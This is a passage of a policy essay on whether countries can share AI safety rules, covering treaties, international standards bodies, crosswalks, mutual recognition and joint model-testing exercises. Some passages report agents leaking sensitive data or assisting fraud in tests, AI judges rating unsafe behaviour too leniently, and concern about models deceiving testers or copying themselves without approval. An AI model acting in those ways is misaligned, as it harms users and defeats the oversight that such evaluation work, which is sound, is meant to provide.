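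A more serious difficulty is that governments can understand each other and still refuse to agree. Misreading French culture was not the reason the United States and Britain turned down the Paris statement. Russia apparently rejected the word "negotiate" because it understood what the word implied, so a better translation would not have helped. The 2020 paper is more convincing on why cooperation is possible than on why it so often fails.

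### Is it a difference in law?

The legal explanation predicts that governments will support international rules that resemble their own and resist those that would force them to change. The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (September 2026) is a good test of this prediction because it calls for mandatory testing before release. It also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of ability.

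Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had signed the document when Finland published it. Germany and Spain, which already apply the EU's rules on testing frontier models, were among the signatories. Singapore's prime minister also signed, although Singapore has no such legal duty. Other signatories included Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, which helped found China's WAICO, and Australia and the United Arab Emirates, which belong to the American-led Pax Silica. Neither the United States nor China had signed.

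Signing an appeal is much easier than passing a law, so Singapore's support does not prove that it would accept a binding duty. Law could matter more once governments start negotiating a treaty, but most attempts so far have failed before reaching that stage. To ratify a treaty, a US president needs the support of two-thirds of the senators who vote, which is difficult to get. Differences in law could also slow talks over details, such as which incidents developers must report.

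### Is it strategic competition?

If competition is the main obstacle, the leading powers will avoid commitments that could make them lose a technological lead or give up a weapon, but they will accept less demanding ones, including with each other. This explanation fits the most cases. The United States and China both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which committed them to little, and both stayed out of the Paris Call, which calls for outside evaluation. Trump also stated this motive openly when he spoke of preserving American leadership.

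Rivalry explains Britain's behaviour less well. Britain declined to sign the 2025 Paris statement partly because it considered the text too weak on security. It may have wanted to stay close to Washington, but it did not give that as a reason. China did sign, which fits the rivalry explanation only if signing put it at no disadvantage. That is plausible, because the statement was not binding.

The explanation also has a weakness, because one can describe almost any refusal as competition after the fact. It is more useful for making predictions, such as that Washington and Beijing will find it easier to share warnings about incidents than to let foreign inspectors examine an unreleased model.

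| Explanation | Case that fits | Case that does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Different values | China did not sign the Seoul statement | China signed in Paris in 2025, while the United States and Britain refused |
| Different domestic law | The EU and South Korea have similar laws and signed the same declarations | The United States and Britain changed position without passing an AI law |
| Strategic competition | The United States and Russia resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons | Britain refused the Paris statement partly because it was weak on security |

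Who leads a country also matters. The United States competed with China under both Biden and Trump, but only Trump's government voted against the UN panel. Competition may explain why a country hesitates, but its leaders decide how much risk to accept to keep a lead. In Geneva, the consensus rule also gave a few reluctant states far more influence than a majority vote would have.

### A framework within a year?

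At the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)).

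Guterres told the Security Council the next day that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to "evaluate and verify risks". He also wants AI companies to be accountable, as companies in aviation and medicine are. His proposal therefore goes further than the New Delhi Declaration, and independent oversight is the part that the strongest AI powers have most reason to resist.

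The main governments start from different positions:

- **United States:** Trump had rejected robust regulation four days before the appeal. Washington has been more willing to talk directly to Beijing than to work through the UN.
- **China:** a foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, called for international cooperation on AI governance in mid-November (EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026)). China usually favours the UN, but it has not said that it would let outsiders inspect its models.
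- **EU:** Commission President Ursula von der Leyen signed the September call to explore an international institution. The EU already has binding rules for frontier models, so it would probably have to change least.
- **Britain:** the government wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026).
- **Japan:** it signed the Paris Call and plans binding duties for the most capable systems at home.

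Neither the United States nor China is known to have accepted Guterres's deadline. Developing countries may be more willing to support a framework if it also gives them access to AI. At the Barbados summit, participants proposed regional pools of computing power and an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

American and Chinese consent to independent checks on their own frontier models would be stronger evidence that rivalry had weakened than a framework adopted by most UN members by November 2027. Both countries have accepted broad UN texts before, so the framework would not be enough by itself. If both governments accept independent checks in principle but cannot reconcile their testing or reporting rules, differences in law will have become the main obstacle.

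## Can countries with different laws share AI safety standards?

Countries with different laws can share ways of managing and testing AI, and some already do. They have made much less progress on shared thresholds, the test results at which a developer or government has to act. China helps write international AI standards but does not belong to the network whose ten members test AI models together.

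### Three things called standards

A management standard describes how an organisation should run its AI work. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, requires a company to put people in charge of AI, assess the risks, keep records and correct problems. An outside auditor can certify the company, but the certificate covers its procedures, not its models, so a certified company could still release a dangerous model. Management standards are easy to share because they leave the law to each country. Banks in Singapore and Paris can use the same procedure to track their legal duties even if those duties differ.

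A test method describes how to measure something about a model, such as its ability to break into a computer network. It specifies the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the scoring. Two laboratories that follow it should get similar results for the same model. The method doesn't determine which results are unacceptable.

Countries can share a measurement and still set different legal thresholds. Police in Sweden, Germany and England all measure the alcohol in drivers' breath, but the English limit is four times the Swedish one, so a driver who is under the limit in London could be committing a crime in Stockholm.

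Most AI thresholds now in law are based on computing power, which is easy to measure but only a rough guide to danger. A threshold based on what a model can do would be more useful, but governments would first need a test they all trusted. They could then agree on a threshold and each enforce it in their own way. For example, if a model gave beginners serious help with a biological weapon, the European Commission could order it off the market, and China could block its compulsory filing. Most governments at the Seoul summit in 2024 promised to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, but they have not announced any.

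### One standard in several countries

The main forum for AI standards is SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). National standards bodies send experts to it. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) counted 39 participating members and 31 published standards. The American standards body, ANSI, runs the secretariat, according to ISO.

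China is one of the committee's most active members. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025), from a European project that follows standards work in China, counted more than 100 Chinese experts. They lead two of the five working groups and have led six published documents, including one on whether people can control automated AI systems. China is also leading work on guidance about generative AI risks.

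Helping to write an international standard does not oblige a country to use it. The country can adopt it word for word, adapt it or just borrow from it. In 2024 Europe adopted ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risks. China borrowed from the same document for a voluntary standard of October 2025 that grades how well organisations manage AI risks. SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) suggests that a company could therefore build one risk process for both markets. That is plausible for the basic steps of identifying, analysing and monitoring risks. But a company would still need some separate evidence for China, because the Chinese standard has its own scoring system and lists "information cocoons", in which people see only content they already like, as a safety risk.

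China's planned standard on generative AI risks will probably differ more from the international guidance. Its main drafters, from Alibaba Cloud, also work on that guidance. At a meeting in December 2025, one of them said they would borrow the international framework but rewrite the technical specifications for China. Many of the Chinese experts present wanted to publish before the international version was ready, partly to gain a first-mover advantage.

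Membership in SC 42 is therefore weak evidence that countries have the same standards. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an assessment of national policies, uses membership as one criterion for a country's capacity to set standards. Membership is easy to check, but it doesn't show how much a country rewrites the standards or whether its companies comply with them.

SC 42 may also be the wrong place to start writing standards for dangerous AI abilities. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal for AI safety institutes to write them instead, because their expertise would let them work faster. However, other countries might see the institutes as less legitimate. The 2024 paper on safety institutes discusses a compromise in which the institutes contribute to SC 42, since most of the committee's members lack deep technical knowledge of AI.

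Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard for testing generative AI through benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026) calls it the first international standard of its kind. The proposal was on the agenda when the SC 42 committee met in Singapore in April 2026.

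### Europe's late standards

The EU is writing its own standards for the AI Act, and delays in finishing them were one reason it postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems. The Commission requested the standards in 2023, according to Euronews (2025). Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, blames limited resources, a very large and diverse committee, and requests for standards in areas that had no established good practice yet. He points out that other industries have had the same problem. Nearly all radio equipment manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessments until the EU approved cybersecurity standards for their products in 2025.

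In October 2025 the standards bodies took what they called exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. They asked a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts and allowed standards to skip the final vote if the public consultation went well, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The faster pace made openness a more sensitive issue, and on 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

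The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It covers the quality management system that the AI Act requires of companies offering high-risk systems (CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026)). It has had legal effect since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Companies that follow the standard can presume they meet that requirement, but they still need the other standards for matters such as cybersecurity and logging.

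The EU could have relied on ISO/IEC 42001 but decided it needed a standard written for its own law. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) explains that companies already using ISO/IEC 42001 can consult a mapping between their existing system and the AI Act's duties. They can reuse some of their work but have to fill the gaps. This weakens the case for American business groups' request that Vietnam accept standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 as a way of meeting its high-risk requirements.

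The delay has probably also reduced the EU's influence. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argued that European norms could spread through international standards, but predicted competition because the United States and China increasingly treated AI standards as a national security matter. For most of the time since, the EU has had no finished standard for its AI law that others could copy.

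### Mapping one framework onto another

Governments can keep their own frameworks and publish a table, often called a crosswalk, that shows which parts correspond. Singapore and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published one on 13 October 2023, two days after the Reuters story that started the talk of an East-West divide. It shows companies how following Singapore's AI Verify can help them meet the criteria of the American risk framework, and vice versa (Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework*). A second crosswalk, from NIST (2025), covers generative AI.

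A crosswalk, which matches the requirements of one framework to those of another, takes few resources to produce, and neither government has to change its rules. It mainly saves companies paperwork. Both of these frameworks are voluntary, so no regulator has to accept the result. A crosswalk also cannot supply a test that one side lacks.

A crosswalk matching Chinese safety tests to Western ones would have large gaps. China Media Project found that sample questions for China's chatbot tests check whether a model recognises human rights advocacy as a possible threat to state power. No Western framework has an equivalent. Tests on personal data or fraud would be easier to match, so a useful crosswalk would have to compare individual tests and ignore the overall pass mark.

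### What mutual recognition demands

Under mutual recognition, a government accepts another country's tests or certificates in place of its own. The EU and the United States do this for inspections of medicine factories, even though their medicines laws differ. Before the system could work fully, the US Food and Drug Administration had to assess the inspectorates of all EU member states, finishing in 2019. Each side can still inspect factories itself and decides separately which medicines people may buy.

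Countries go further in aviation. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, they recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness if the rules behind them meet a common minimum. But even this system depends on trust between regulators. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, China grounded the aircraft in March 2019, before the United States did. European regulators then did their own review and let the plane return to service two months after the United States had.

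At an event in June 2026, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, used aviation to argue for compatible digital rules in Southeast Asia. Her Indonesian counterpart, Meutya Hafid, complained there that technology companies had to deal with "11 countries with 11 sets of the rules" (Marketing-Interactive, *Singapore and Indonesia call for a pragmatic approach to AI sovereignty*, 2026). Teo promised that Singapore would work to align the region's approaches to AI governance when it chairs ASEAN in 2027 (Baharudin, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, 2026).

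Governments do not yet have many AI safety checks that they could recognise from one another. The EU will let the makers of most high-risk systems check their own products, so a foreign government that accepted those checks would be relying on the company's own assessment. Britain's AI Security Institute is a more credible tester, but it depends on developers' consent and doesn't issue certificates. Models also change more often than aircraft designs. A developer may update a chatbot weeks after a test, and governments would have to agree on which updates require a new test.

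Some groundwork for sharing standards exists. The AI Act lets testing bodies in other countries carry out the outside assessments it requires if the EU has an agreement with the country. In October 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) approved a joint group to write guidance on designing assessment schemes for AI. The EU also accepts a form of equivalence within its own law. According to the preamble to the European Union regulation, the amendments of July 2026 let the Commission limit some AI Act requirements for products where another EU law protects people equally well. Judging a foreign law equivalent would be harder because the EU could not correct that law later.

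Mutual recognition would be easiest for products with a narrow purpose, such as software that reads X-rays. But when one side has more bargaining power, recognition may go only one way, as in the medical device clause of Indonesia's trade agreement with the United States.

### Testing the same models together

Governments can also run tests together without recognising each other's results, as members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science do. The members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, so the network already includes both sides of the supposed East-West divide.

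The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and ran its first joint test that month. Its second, in February 2025, examined how well models followed safety rules in different languages (Australia's Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and refocused on the science of evaluation (UK AISI, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*).

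The third exercise tested AI agents. In the half led by Singapore, two models worked through tasks that could lead them to leak sensitive information or assist fraud. The organisers used about 1,500 tasks and nine languages, including Mandarin, Hindi and Kiswahili. Two other models judged whether the agents had behaved safely, and people from the participating countries checked the judgments.

The agents did badly, with the better one behaving safely in at most 57 percent of tasks in any language and the other in at most 35 percent. In an earlier exercise that used ordinary conversations, the best results were about 99 percent. The two exercises used different models and topics, so the drop does not measure exactly how much riskier agents are. The AI judges disagreed with the human reviewers in 23 and 28 percent of cases, and in most languages they were too lenient (UK AISI's *International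 joint testing exercise*).

In the other half, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested the hacking skills of two open models, repeating the tests with different settings. One model became less accurate when they increased the randomness of its answers, while the other hardly changed. Faults in the test environment appeared in 13 to 40 percent of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may have understated the models' abilities.

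*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains that the organisers cared more about such problems of method than about the scores. These problems are serious for regulators. If a law banned models above a certain hacking score, the same model could be legal in Australia and illegal in the EU because two laboratories had chosen different settings. Countries need to agree on a testing method before they can set a meaningful common threshold.

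Singapore and South Korea studied this problem in a smaller experiment on data leaks. They agreed on the main features of the agent and the criteria for judging it, then independently built two test environments to see whether the findings would differ. The agents carried out 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival (*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026)). Few companies or regulators would repeat a test in this way, but doing so can show whether a result comes from the model or from how the test was built.

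The network finished its first guide to good practice in 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The guide gives testers advice on choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities (UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026)). It builds partly on American guidance. The United States is a member of the network but is not listed as a participant in the third exercise. In February, the US institute promised to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network as well as for rigorous measurement (NIST 2026).

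### China outside the network

China is not a member of the network but has its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment described the association as promising for international cooperation because it gave prominence to experts who seemed sincerely worried about catastrophic risks and wanted common standards.

China's absence limits what the network can do. Its members can test Chinese open models without permission, but they cannot examine unreleased ones, and Chinese developers have less reason to adopt methods they didn't help write. But the network also has reasons to be careful about admitting China. A good test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons may contain information useful to an attacker, and governments that regard each other as military rivals will not want to share such tests. China could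 still join exercises on less sensitive subjects, such as data leaks or fraud.

Europeans and Chinese already talk in other forums. In July 2026 the chair of the European committee on AI standards, Sebastian Hallensleben, joined a forum in Shanghai where Europeans and Chinese standards officials discussed possible cooperation on testing and governance (CEN-CENELEC (2026)). They announced no joint standard or test. In an action plan published in 2025, China called for sharing information about threats and for faster work on safety standards through ISO, the IEC and the UN's telecommunications agency, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

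### What scientists have agreed

Chinese and Western scientists have agreed on more than their governments have, partly because they don't have to carry out what they sign. The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in Britain in October 2023 and have brought together researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they urged states to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and develop ways to verify safety claims. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants asked governments to make the red lines verifiable.

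These red lines resemble thresholds, but a regulator could not apply them yet. Someone would first have to decide, for instance, how much help with a weapon is too much and how to measure that help.

The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 focused on research. More than 100 participants from 11 countries had met in Singapore in April, including people from American and Chinese universities and leading AI companies. They sorted research priorities into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of systems after release. The Singapore Consensus argues that even competitors can gain from sharing some of this work. For example, a better way to detect when a model is deceiving its testers would help a laboratory in Beijing as much as one in San Francisco and give neither much commercial advantage.

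The cooperation continued in November 2025, when a report published at China's World Internet Conference proposed a global framework for managing frontier risks, centred on the UN. According to AI Safety in China, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led about 40 contributors. Such groups attract people who already take the risks seriously, so their agreement is a poor guide to what governments will accept. But it does show that experts can describe the dangers in the same terms despite differences in language and politics.

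### How similar is safety practice?

In late 2025, Chinese developers were still behind Western ones in testing for dangerous abilities. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites earlier research which found that Western laboratories defined such abilities in their safety frameworks and tested for them, while Chinese laboratories acknowledged the practice but had not adopted it systematically. The Shanghai AI Laboratory was a partial exception, because its evaluations built on global best practice, according to AI Frontiers.

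Practice changed in 2026, when Z.ai delayed the release of a model's weights and Moonshot AI removed hacking data from its training. These are only two companies' decisions, and both concern cyberattacks rather than biological weapons or loss of control. Concordia AI, which monitors frontier models, reported in May that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported a severalfold rise in its risk indices.

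The paper on emergency preparedness proposes a way for countries with different laws to use the same safety tests. China could extend its existing requirements for generative AI to include tests for dangerous abilities, with stronger safeguards for riskier models. A Chinese company would send its results to China's internet regulator, and a company selling in Europe would use the same test to meet its duties under the AI Act. China could keep the political questions in its filing unchanged.

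### Do different rules make AI less safe?

Some people expect different rules to cause a race to the bottom, in which developers move to countries with lax rules and governments weaken their own laws to stop them from leaving. Others see a benefit in variety. The American judge Louis Brandeis argued in 1932 that a state could serve as a "laboratory" for new policies without risk to the rest of the country. On this view, adopting a single worldwide rule too early could spread the same mistake to every country.

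There is little evidence so far that developers move to escape safety rules. Leading American developers have stayed in California under its frontier AI law. The start-up Manus moved from China to Singapore in 2025, but access to American investment and technology seems to have mattered more than safety rules. Moving also doesn't exempt a company from the EU's AI Act, which applies to anyone who sells in the EU. A company can avoid the Act only by giving up European customers, as Meta did in 2024 when it chose not to release an image-capable model in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation.

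There is more evidence for the fear that governments will undercut each other. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI partly to reduce costs, and an American trade association then cited the European and South Korean delays in arguing that Vietnam should delay too. But not all governments are weakening their rules. Vietnam kept its start date, Japan plans to add penalties, and New York set a shorter deadline for incident reports than California.

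A different weakness in the case for experiments is that hardly anyone is measuring the results. China's labelling rules came before the EU's, so European officials could have studied whether labels reduced deception. A useful study would have to measure how often platforms missed unlabelled fakes and whether people noticed the labels. Governments also copy each other before results exist. Chinese officials may have borrowed from California's law on AI companions for their draft of December 2025, which came out before the Californian law took effect.

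Experiments have taught governments something about how to introduce rules. For example, problems arise when a law is due to take effect before its technical standards or online portal are ready. But these lessons don't establish which rules prevent harm.

Open-weight models are the strongest argument for common rules. Once a developer in Hangzhou publishes a model's weights, someone in Berlin can download, modify and run them at home. The EU can act against companies that sell the model or build products on it, but it cannot recall private copies. A strict law in one country therefore gives its people little protection from a model released legally in another, even if the developer never relocates. Brandeis's argument assumed that a failed experiment would harm only the state that tried it, which isn't true of open-weight models.

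Even here, some companies take care when the law is lax, as Z.ai and Moonshot did by adopting precautions voluntarily. But a competitor could release a similar model without those precautions, and one such release would undo much of the benefit.

### Which rules need to match?

The case for identical rules is strongest where one country's failure can harm people everywhere. If the harm stays within a country, governments can usually learn from each other without having the same law.

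| Safety matter | What countries need to share | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the weights of models with dangerous abilities | Test method and threshold | Regulator and penalties |
| Keeping models contained during tests | Minimum precautions | Inspections and penalties |
| Serious incidents | Definitions, contacts and basic facts | Reporting deadlines and fines |
| Marks in AI-generated content | Format that platforms everywhere can read | Which content needs a visible label |
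| Hiring and lending | Test methods and experience | The rules themselves |

A common threshold for releasing model weights would be the hardest to negotiate, because it would sometimes require a company to withhold a valuable product. It would also have to include every country with a capable developer. An agreement among the network's ten members would leave out China, which produces many of the strongest open models. The EU may want a broader agreement, since *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that Brussels was considering a global AI deal after the American midterm elections.

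Sharing incident reports requires much less agreement. California and Vietnam set different reporting deadlines, but both could share what the system did, who was harmed, and whether the same fault could occur elsewhere. Aviation again offers a model. When an aircraft crashes, the country where it happened notifies the countries that registered, designed and built it. The purpose of the investigation is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame. An AI company is more likely to report a near miss if the report does not automatically lead to a fine.

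Sharing information also has risks, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a hospital's computers could help someone repeat the attack. Canada's AI safety institute recommends that evaluators publish their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as data about biological weapons and ways around a model's safeguards. Governments could handle incidents similarly, warning every country immediately but sending the technical details only to those that need them to repair their systems.
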